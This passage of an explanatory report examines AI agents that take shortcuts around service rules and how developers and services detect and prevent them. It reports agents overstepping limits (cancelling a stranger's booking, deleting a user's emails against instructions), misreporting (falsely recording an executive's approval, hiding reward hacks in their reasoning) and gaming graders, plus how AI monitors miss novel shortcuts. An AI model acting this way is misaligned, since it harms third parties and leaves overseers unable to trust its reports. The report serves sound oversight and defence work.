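Policy loopholes are even harder to find in a log. The simulated airline would have to recognise that an upgrade, a flight change and a downgrade, each allowed on its own, together made a forbidden change. A log also doesn't prove that what the agent entered is true. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, an agent filing a regulatory return falsely recorded that the finance chief had approved it by email, and the regulator's simulated portal accepted the return.

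A shortcut draws complaints only if someone notices a loss and suspects the cause. Someone who disappears from a waitlist may assume they pressed the wrong button, and nobody notices when an early booking leaves one fewer place for everyone else. Even intrusions can go unnoticed, as they did at the two organisations that Anthropic made contact with after its July review.

### Reading the transcript

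A transcript contains the user's request, the steps that led to the action and often a stated reason, all of which the service's log lacks. The median transcript in Lee and colleagues' longer runs was 169 kilobytes, which is very roughly 28,000 words, or two hours of reading. People can check samples, but programs have to do most of the checking.

The simplest programs apply fixed rules, such as flagging any run in which the agent opened the grader's files. Thaman used rules of this kind and checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. With a sample of 50, however, as many as 7% of all unflagged runs could still contain exploits. Because most runs were unflagged, the rules could have missed about as many exploits as they found.

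Fixed rules also catch only tricks that somebody has thought of. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) compared rules with AI monitors. The agent being monitored matched orders to delivery records and saw a score for the share it had marked complete. It could raise this score by dropping difficult orders from the list or marking unfinished ones as complete. Two rules caught all 14 runs in which it tried this, with one false alarm among 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the better of the AI monitors, caught nine, also with one false alarm.

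Kezendirane then added a trick in which the agent padded the list with easy extra orders, which neither the rules nor the monitors' instructions mentioned. In five runs and then 25 more, Gemini usually described the padding correctly but never flagged it. A smaller model flagged all 25 later runs, but its explanations for the first five described things that had not happened. Neither result suggests that a monitor will reliably recognise a new kind of shortcut, though both models were small by current standards.

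AI judges can also be misled by an agent's confident tone. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, asked five models to identify runs in which an agent had wrongly claimed success on customer service tasks. Each judge's score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other run, so guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, while a much simpler program that counted words scored 0.83. The judges relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed in the database.

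### Three models as judges

The most detailed test of AI judges on shortcuts comes from Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*. Their agents had to repair faults in open-source software, where a correct repair often already exists in public. Ludwig and colleagues sorted shortcuts by where the agent looked for that repair:

- **Upstream:** the project's public website, including its code and discussions.
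- **Local history:** later versions of the code left on the test machine.
- **Memory:** code the model recalls from its training and then writes into its solution. Merely thinking about such code doesn't count.
- **Other:** anything else, such as searching the disk for a newer copy or for the hidden tests.

Three open-weight models read each transcript and decided for each category whether the agent had succeeded, tried and failed, or not tried. The majority verdict counted, and if all three disagreed, the run was treated as a failed attempt. The same three models were also the agents, so each sometimes judged its own work. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested two other judges for favouritism towards their own work and found no significant effect.

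On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks, the results were:

| Agent | Internet access | Tried a shortcut | Shortcut succeeded | Tasks solved | Tasks solved when told to work independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Yes | 60.7% | 43.8% | 80.6% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 58.7% | 25.2% | 71.2% | 73.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Yes | 84.7% | 71.2% | 87.7% | 75.3% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No | 83.3% | 23.9% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
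| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | Yes | 90.1% | 79.2% | 89.6% | 76.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | No | 91.0% | 34.0% | 76.9% | 79.0% |

Without internet access, the agents attempted shortcuts about as often, but far fewer attempts succeeded, and nearly all the successful ones relied on memory. An instruction to work independently, which named the forbidden sources, reduced the rate of attempts to between 9.4% and 14.2%. With this instruction, scores fell by 7.2 to 12.7 percentage points when the agents had internet access, and changed by between −0.1 and +2.1 points when they didn't. The paper's text reports only that scores fell by 0.1 to 12.7 points, which omits the two small gains.

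On DeepSWE, a second set of 113 tasks, the agents tried shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs but seldom succeeded. Suppressing the attempts changed scores by −5.6 to +4.7 points.

Scores alone would greatly understate how often these agents took shortcuts. With internet access, Qwen used a shortcut to solve its task in 72.1% of runs, but its score fell by only 12.7 points when it had to work independently. It could evidently have solved most of those tasks without a shortcut.

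The attempt rates also depend on what counts as a shortcut. Ludwig and colleagues' judges treated a command that lists a project's entire version history as cheating, but Gui accepts it as normal engineering practice. Gui also doesn't count recalling a fix from training as cheating, because the model already has that knowledge when the run begins.

### How well the judges agreed with people

Two of the researchers read 400 of Qwen's transcripts, 100 from each setting, and agreed with the panel about attempts in 87.8% of them. The breakdown is less flattering:

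| Instruction and internet access | Attempts people found | Of these, panel caught | Panel's flags that were right | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with internet | 91 | 91 | 91 of 96 | 95% |
| Ordinary, without | 82 | 80 | 80 of 91 | 87% |
| Work independently, with internet | 33 | 20 | 20 of 21 | 86% |
| Work independently, without | 14 | 4 | 4 of 11 | 83% |

In the last setting, the panel agreed with the researchers less often than a panel that never flagged anything would have (86%). The panel was good at confirming shortcuts when nearly every run had one, but poor at finding them when they were rare. It also missed 13 of 33 attempts in the third setting, so the instruction to work independently may have reduced attempts by less than the headline figures indicate. The researchers' judgments may also contain errors, since only one person read each transcript.

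A majority vote should make a panel more accurate than its members. If each of three judges is right with probability *p* and they err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

```
all three right:      p³
exactly two right:    3p²(1 − p)
majority right:       p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

with p = 0.85:        0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939
```

If three judges are each right 85% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. The gain comes entirely from cases in which two judges outvote one that is wrong. If all three always make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 85%. If they give identical verdicts on half of the transcripts and err independently on the rest, accuracy is about 89%.

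Language models do share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The majority was right 72% of the time, where independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and the best single model did almost exactly as well as the panel. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes from the average correlation between two judges' errors, which was 0.391:

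```
effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

nine judges:      9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2
three judges:     3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391) = 1.7
```

Comparing sentences is very different from reading transcripts, so the figure for three judges may not apply to Ludwig and colleagues' panel. But the panel's results also suggest that its judges shared errors. If three judges err independently and each is right with probability *p*, their votes split in a fraction 3*p*(1 − *p*) of cases. In the last setting the judges split on 16.6% of Qwen's transcripts, so if their errors were independent, each judge would be right 94% of the time and the majority 99%. The researchers agreed with the panel on only 83% of the transcripts they sampled. The sample favoured tasks whose results differed between settings, which may have been harder to judge, and this may explain part of the gap.

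### When shortcuts are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if it is looking for something rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1 run in 1,000 contains a shortcut, and that a detector catches 90% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In 100,000 runs:

```
   100 runs with a shortcut:     90 flagged,  10 missed
99,900 clean runs:              999 flagged by mistake

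share of flags that are right = 90 / (90 + 999) = 8%
```

About eleven in twelve flags are wrong, even though the detector misjudges few runs. If half of all runs contained a shortcut, 99% of its flags would be right. This is one reason a detector tested on agents that often cheat can perform worse in ordinary use. It doesn't fully explain the results for Ludwig and colleagues' panel, which also caught a smaller proportion of attempts when they were rare, probably because the remaining attempts were less obvious.

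A detector with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. In this example, people would read 1,089 transcripts instead of 100,000. At two hours each, that is about a year's work for one person, though a detector that points to the suspicious step would shorten it considerably. OpenAI uses this kind of filter to monitor the coding agents its staff use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a model reviews the agents' actions and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. A review after the session is too late to prevent harm such as the loss of a stranger's booking, but the company can still warn whoever was affected and correct the agent's model.

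A developer's reviewers also have to separate shortcuts from honest mistakes, which are much more common. An agent that mistakenly books the wrong class and reports success may look like one that took a shortcut if reviewers see only the result.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

The model's written reasoning often shows whether the agent knew the rule it broke, which a server log cannot show. In a sample of Lee and colleagues' runs where the rule appeared only in an internal document, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it in 87 of 98 cases.

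Reasoning that admits a shortcut is therefore strong evidence that the agent took one, but the lack of an admission is only weak evidence that it didn't. Among Thaman's models that showed their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%. The justifications also rarely sounded like admissions of wrongdoing. A reviewer looking for signs of bad intent could easily overlook one agent's explanation that opening the grader's index would be "much more efficient" than searching the logs.

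*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes cases in which a model included a trick in a program but left it out of the accompanying reasoning or presented it there as a precaution. The model could recognise such tricks as reward hacking, but rationalised them when it evaluated its own work. The paper also cites earlier findings that training can make models disclose more, and that penalising disclosure can make them obscure what they did. A developer who penalises every admission may therefore lose evidence of the behaviour without stopping it.

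Detecting one of Ludwig and colleagues' categories, recalling a repair from memory, depends almost entirely on the agent's written reasoning. A judge can see an agent download a repair, but can usually tell that the agent remembered one only if the agent says so. When the instructions forbade recalling code, Qwen's detected memory attempts fell from 32.8% to 13.0% of runs with internet access. Some of that drop may have occurred because Qwen mentioned its memory less often, not because it used it less.

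### Closing the shortcut and running the task again

A transcript can show that an agent took a shortcut, but not whether the shortcut changed the result. Kezendirane checks this in scripted examples by undoing the suspected manipulation in the final records and recalculating the score. In three runs, the agent had a perfect visible score but had correctly completed only half of the orders. It made honest mistakes in one run, marked unfinished orders as complete in another, and dropped orders from its list in the third. The recalculated score stayed at 1.0 for the honest run and fell to 0.5 for the other two.

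Prasad and colleagues compared agents' results on a public test and a hidden one. Agents had to predict values in a table, and in one version the training data and the public test data contained rows from the same people or devices. An agent could look up a person's earlier values instead of learning the general pattern. This didn't work on the hidden test set, which contained only new people. In the prediction tasks that had a real pattern to learn, the median rise in error from the public to the hidden test was 1.005 for runs that AI judges had labelled as reward hacking and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so their labels and the rise in error don't independently confirm each other.

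The judges labelled 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking, but the label is broad enough to include runs in which the agent merely optimised for the public test. In half of the runs, the agent was not warned against relying on people who appeared more than once, and looking up a customer's history is normal practice when the same customers will return. However, a further check supports calling these runs hacking. In six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the runs that both judges labelled as hacking showed signs that the agent recognised the problem.

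Chen and colleagues compared agents' scores before and after removing the leaked scenario names from their drone game, which showed roughly how much the leak had helped. This comparison works less well when an agent can reach the same result without the shortcut, as Qwen's small drop in score showed. Agents may also keep looking for a shortcut after it is removed, so researchers still have to read the transcripts of the second run.

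The owner of a booking service could also use this method by giving an agent the same errand on two test copies of the system, one with the ownership check and one without. But the owner has to know about the missing check to build the second copy. Aikido knew which two faults to put in its gym app because Bird's agent had already found them.

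## What prevents it: server checks, permissions, approval, instructions and training

The gym's software provider could have found and fixed both faults without an agent's help. A service can make a shortcut impossible for every caller. Agent makers, users and model developers can also prevent unintended shortcuts, but less reliably, because they can only make an agent less able or less inclined to take them.

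### Checks and tests by the service

The most reliable measure is to enforce every rule on the server, as the corrected version of Lena's studio does. This works against untested agents and people using scripts, whether or not they have read the rule. It need not hinder legitimate work, as Thaman's stricter test environment showed.

The service has to protect every endpoint, because an agent that is refused at one may try another. TechRepublic recommends checks on operations that read data as well as on those that change or delete it. The checks on reading matter because an agent needs a stranger's booking number before it can cancel the booking.

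The main drawback of server checks is the programming time they take, but they also reduce flexibility. If the studio's receptionist used to book regulars early as a favour, a strict server will block those bookings too until someone writes an exception for staff.

To find missing ownership checks before an agent does, a tester needs only two accounts:

```
for each request that takes a booking's number:
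    as member A: make a booking
    as member B: send the request with the number of A's booking
    expect: the server refuses, and A's booking is unchanged
```

This harms nobody, because both accounts belong to the tester. The last line includes the state of A's booking because a faulty server might delete the record and then return an error. A program can generate these tests from a list of endpoints, since a missing ownership check looks much the same in any service. Forty endpoints and three kinds of caller (the owner, another member and a staff member) would give 120 cases. Running them takes minutes, but somebody has to decide the right answer for each.

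The booking limit needs a separate test to check that the server accepts a booking seven days ahead and refuses one eight days ahead. No program can work out the seven-day limit from the endpoints, because the studio chose it. Someone has to list the studio's rules and write a test for each.

In its statement on the gym case, ASD advised companies that build online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities, using AI if helpful, and to have "appropriate authentication processes". Scanning could have found the cancellation fault, but authentication would not have helped because Bird's agent had a valid login.

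A service can also give an agent ordinary tasks on a test copy of its system and read the transcripts. Bird's agent found the booking fault within minutes of a routine request, so this may be a quick way to find rules that only the web page enforces. The copy must contain no real members.

### Reversible cancellations and stated rules

Bird's agent could not put the other member back on the waitlist. A server can avoid this problem by marking a booking as cancelled instead of deleting it, recording its place in the queue, and emailing the owner a link to undo the change. The email would also tell the owner, the one person with a reason to complain, that the booking was cancelled.

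Making a removal from a waitlist reversible causes almost no disruption, because restoring one person only moves the others back to where they were. A confirmed place in a full class is harder to restore. The studio must either hold it empty until the undo period ends or give it to someone who may then lose it.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) emphasises reversibility. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and, until standards mature, to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. It is written for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, so some of its measures are far too elaborate for a business such as a gym.

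A service can also publish an API for agents and state its rules there. If the description of the booking function includes the seven-day limit, an agent that skips the page will still see it. The server can also help by explaining its refusals. A message such as "Bookings for this class open on Thursday at 7:00" gives the agent a permitted next step, while an error with no explanation may lead it to try something else.

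A stated rule affects only agents that would follow it, so the server still has to enforce it. An official API also has a commercial drawback, because it makes automated booking easier. Popular classes might then fill within seconds of opening, which would be hard on members who book by hand.

### Narrow and short-lived permissions

An agent that logs in as its user can usually do everything the user can. A narrower permission might let Lena's agent view the timetable and make bookings but not cancel them. The server would then reject a cancellation request from the agent, even if the cancel function had no ownership check.

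This kind of limit is easier to apply consistently than an ownership check. It depends only on which function the agent calls, so a service can enforce it once, in front of all its endpoints. It would not have stopped the early booking, because the agent needs permission to make bookings.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires, with credentials that expire when the task is done. For high-impact actions, it recommends issuing a credential only when the agent needs it. Expiry is most useful against stray tokens like those in the GitHub and PocketOS cases, which might have expired before an agent found them. It would have done little in the gym case, where the agent was using a current login for a current task.

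The same guidance recommends giving each agent an identity separate from its user's. The studio could issue Lena's agent its own credential, linked to her membership, so that the log recorded whether she or the agent had sent a request. It could also set lower limits for agents, such as one booking a day.

Users can't set up most of this alone, as Crane found with Railway's tokens. If a service offers only a full login, the agent's maker can still restrict which calls the harness passes on, but this works only if the agent has no other way to reach the service. An agent with a command line and the user's login can send its own requests without going through the harness. Narrow permissions also take more setup, and the agent more often stops partway through a task because it lacks access.

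### Approval before a step that cannot be undone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, the agent began deleting messages. The harness had apparently dropped the instruction to wait when it shortened the text to fit the model's limits. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer.

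The agent later told her that it remembered the rule and had broken it. Its answer is weak evidence against the explanation about shortened text, because her question had just reminded it of the rule.

Yue had asked for an approval step, but only in words that the model had to read and follow. A harness can enforce one instead:

```
before running a tool call:
    if it only reads data:                      run it
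    if it is on the list of permitted changes:  run it
    otherwise:   show the user what will change, and wait
```

This code runs outside the model, so shortening the model's text cannot remove it. In guidance published on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which steps need approval. The gym case shows why, since an agent that considers a cancellation a harmless test won't see a need to ask about it. The guidance also calls for ways to interrupt or halt an agent during a task, which Yue lacked on her phone.

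The harness has to determine what each call will do. That is simple if the agent calls a tool named `cancelBooking`, but much harder if it asks to run a 50-line script from the command line. The approval message also has to tell the user enough to decide. Lena would have no reason to refuse if the message only said "Allow cancelBooking(48213)?" A more useful message would be "This cancels a booking that is not in your list", but to write it, the harness would have to compare the booking number with her own bookings.

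The obvious way to be safe is to ask before every step, but this trains people to stop reading. Suppose that it takes 10 seconds to read a prompt properly, and that preventing a harmful step is worth an hour of the user's time. If *q* is the share of prompts that concern a harmful step, reading is worthwhile only when:

```
q × 3,600 seconds > 10 seconds
that is, when    q > 1 in 360
```

With invented but plausible shares, the result depends on how often the agent asks:

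| When the agent asks | Prompts about a harmful step | Expected benefit of reading one | Worth 10 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every step | 1 in 2,000 | 1.8 seconds | No |
| Before every change to data | 1 in 200 | 18 seconds | Yes |
| Only before steps that affect others or can't be undone | 1 in 20 | 180 seconds | Yes |

People approve every step without reading partly out of laziness, but also because nearly all the prompts are harmless, and each harmless one makes the next seem less worth reading. They also don't decide afresh at each prompt whether to read it, so someone who has pressed "yes" a thousand times may press it again when an important prompt arrives.

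Lena has less reason to read the prompts if the harm falls on someone else. If she considers a stranger's place on a waitlist worth one minute of her time, reading a prompt is worthwhile only when *q* exceeds 1 in 6, so even the rarest prompts in the table are not worth reading. The approval step then protects the stranger only to the extent that Lena cares about them.

The cancellation alarmed Bird, so he might well have refused it if the agent had asked first. A user is less likely to refuse the early booking, because the user gains from it and the approval prompt would describe an ordinary booking. ASD recommends that people review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that may affect other users, but a user's approval does not mean that the gym has approved.

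The harness can block an action where a prompt would not reliably prevent it. Neely (2026), in *Governance earns its keep when it stops a successful-looking task*, similarly distinguishes a budget alert, which someone has to read, from a spending limit, which takes effect automatically. Neely accepts that a hard stop at the wrong moment can also do damage, which for a gym booking would be a missed class.

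### What instructions achieve

Anyone can easily tell an agent its limits. In tests, this has worked best when the instruction stated a clear prohibition or the purpose of a rule, as in the sales setting and at the simulated airline. Bird could have described the results he would not accept, even though he could not have foreseen the cancellation fault. For example, he could have told the agent to do only what the booking page allows, to leave other members' bookings alone, and to report back if the class was full. The last instruction would have given the agent an acceptable way to finish without a booking.

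Instructions still fail too often to be the only protection. They failed in Anthropic's tests with broken web pages and at PocketOS. SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, which included thousands of test runs, 19.2% of runs had agents exceeding the authority their users had granted.

An imperfect instruction helps a single user more than it helps a service. Suppose 1 task in 100 offers a shortcut, and an instruction cuts the rate at which agents take these shortcuts from 90% to 10%. Over 200 tasks, one user's agent would take an average of 0.2 shortcuts instead of 1.8, and the user may never see it take another. A service with 10,000 members whose agents each did 200 tasks under the same instruction would still face about 2,000 shortcuts.

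The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may bypass even the standing, system-level instructions that a developer or operator gives a model. It recommends combining explicit "do-not-do" rules with hard constraints that the agent cannot override, such as lists of forbidden calls. Andrew Kay of Illumio similarly told Information Age that security can't rest "solely on whether an AI understands what is appropriate".

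### The developers' published rules

Model developers also publish standing instructions for their models. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgement when they meet a situation that their instructions do not cover, but still to do what people intend and to accept human oversight. An agent that finds an unguarded API is in such a situation.

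The version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier already listed controlling side effects and "staying within bounds" among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that an agent should fill in missing details itself but carefully control its effects on the real world.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions. Several provisions that he describes bear on shortcuts:

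- The model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, and check with the user if they might not endorse a request on reflection.
- It should not get around restrictions by delegating a task or acting indirectly.
- It should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even if there are signs that it is in a simulation.

The rule about simulations is meant to prevent the kind of mistake Claude Mythos 5 made when it released harmful code. Under these provisions, an agent should not cancel a stranger's reservation to test a flaw, and Bird's question would have been a good time to check what he wanted.

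They are less clear on whether the early booking is acceptable. OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the Spec, and Lena intends to get into the class. An argument against the booking needs another basis, perhaps the new guidance on following social norms that Constantin (2026) mentions in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Mowshowitz criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. A better example would help with minor rules such as a gym's booking limit.

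The revision also moved the control of side effects from the root level, which users can't change, to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though he reported a Claude model's assessment that it made no practical difference. The change could matter for third parties such as the member on Bird's waitlist, who have no say in what the user overrides.

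Anthropic's counterpart to OpenAI's Model Spec is its constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. In Mowshowitz's comparison, the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Spec consists of principles and rules of action. An agent guided by character has to judge that a missing check is not permission. Such judgement could cover faults nobody has foreseen, but it also makes the agent's behaviour harder for a gym to predict.

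Models do not always follow published rules. In OpenAI's test of compliance with the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The test covers honesty and dangerous content as well as respect for instructions, so the shortfall does not measure how often models take shortcuts. Constantin quotes the company as admitting that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec.

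### Training on reasons

The clearest evidence on how to train such rules into a model comes from Anthropic. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with fictional dilemmas in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They averaged the misbehaviour of Claude Sonnet 4 over three of these, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then trained the model on different sets of examples:

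| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The model resists a temptation much like those in the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of temptation, with more of the model's ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

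Training on examples of good conduct alone helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for that conduct helped much more. The advice examples worked as well as the largest set with about 1/28 as much text, although in them the model only discussed a dilemma and took no action. How closely the answers reflected the constitution also mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit it better, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

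Training on the advice examples also generalised better to other situations. The model trained on them had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour in a separate automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, was trained on cases like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models in situations unlike its training.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour had consisted of conversations without tools. Adding tool descriptions to those conversations substantially reduced misbehaviour in the dilemmas, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Training a model only on conversations without tools may not be enough to prevent misbehaviour when it can act.

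In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of principles before teaching them how to behave. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which principles they had read about first. A developer could use this method to teach a model why services have limits before showing it examples of bookings.

It is uncertain how much these methods would help a gym. In the advice examples, a user can reach a reasonable goal by violating norms or evading oversight, which is close to Lena's position. But booking a class early is a minor breach and less plainly wrong than blackmail, so an agent might not recognise it as a breach. Anthropic reports that its models' alignment has improved substantially since Opus 4.5, partly because of these methods. Yet Aikido's agent, which ran on the later Opus 4.6, usually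 got around the booking limit.

Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The results of Kutasov and colleagues are consistent with this, since they include an example of poor generalisation as well as a way to reduce it. Testing two copies of a model, one with the advice training and one without, on Aikido's app would show whether the benefit extends to minor rules. A gym, however, can't check which training a visiting agent has had.

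### The gym request under each measure

Applied to the events in ABC's account, the measures would have had these effects:

| Measure | Who can take it | Early booking | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking limit on the server | Service | Stopped | No effect |
| Ownership check on the server | Service | No effect | Stopped |
| Test with two accounts | Service | Fault not found | Fault found before an agent could use it |
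| Undo link and email to the owner | Service | No effect | Not stopped, but reversible |
| Rule stated in the API's description | Service | Stopped only if the agent would obey the rule | Little effect |
| Permission to book but not to cancel | Service, with the user | No effect | Stopped |
| Login that expires after the task | Service, with the user | No effect | No effect |
| Approval for steps that affect others or can't be undone | Agent maker and user | Probably not stopped | Stopped if the user read the prompt and refused |
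| Instruction to do only what the page allows | User | Less likely | Less likely |
| Training on reasons | Model developer | Unknown | Perhaps less likely |

The cancellation was more harmful than the early booking but easier to prevent. Several people, including Bird, could each have stopped it. Only the service could reliably have stopped the early booking, because that shortcut gave the user what he wanted and used a function his agent was supposed to have. A gym that cares about its booking limit therefore can't leave enforcement to its members' agents.

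### Who is responsible

Officials have mostly given advice instead of assigning blame. ASD addressed its statement on the gym case to individuals who use agents and to organisations that provide online services or develop software. In its longer guidance, ASD tells organisations to define legal accountability for their agents in advance and to assign responsibility for errors, but lets them decide how to divide that responsibility.

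Kay, one of the experts who spoke to Information Age, said companies must make sure their models and agents are fit for release. Shafiabady, another of the experts, criticised OpenClaw for giving a model tools, API access and planning ability "without strong guardrails". That criticism would put part of the responsibility on the maker of the harness, who is often neither the model's developer nor the user.

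Soon after Anthropic disclosed its security-test incidents in July, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised companies to prepare for such events without waiting for the law to settle. Its lawyers were concerned mainly with evidence, because in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases the party that caused the incident held the main record of it and reviewed that record only after something else prompted a search. They expect this to affect decisions about whether a breach occurred, when a company must give notice, and who can prove what in later proceedings. They suggest that companies check whether their logs could distinguish an agent's actions from routine automated traffic, and whether their contracts require suppliers to report incidents that affect the company.

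According to Neely, OpenAI's Jason Kwon told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited to understand the facts before informing affected parties, but had since learned that it is better to tell them early, even with partial information.

A person who loses a place on a waitlist is in a weaker position than the companies in those cases. The agent's user has the transcript, and the software provider has the log of the cancellation. Unless one of them gets in touch, the person has no evidence that an agent was involved and no obvious reason to ask for any.
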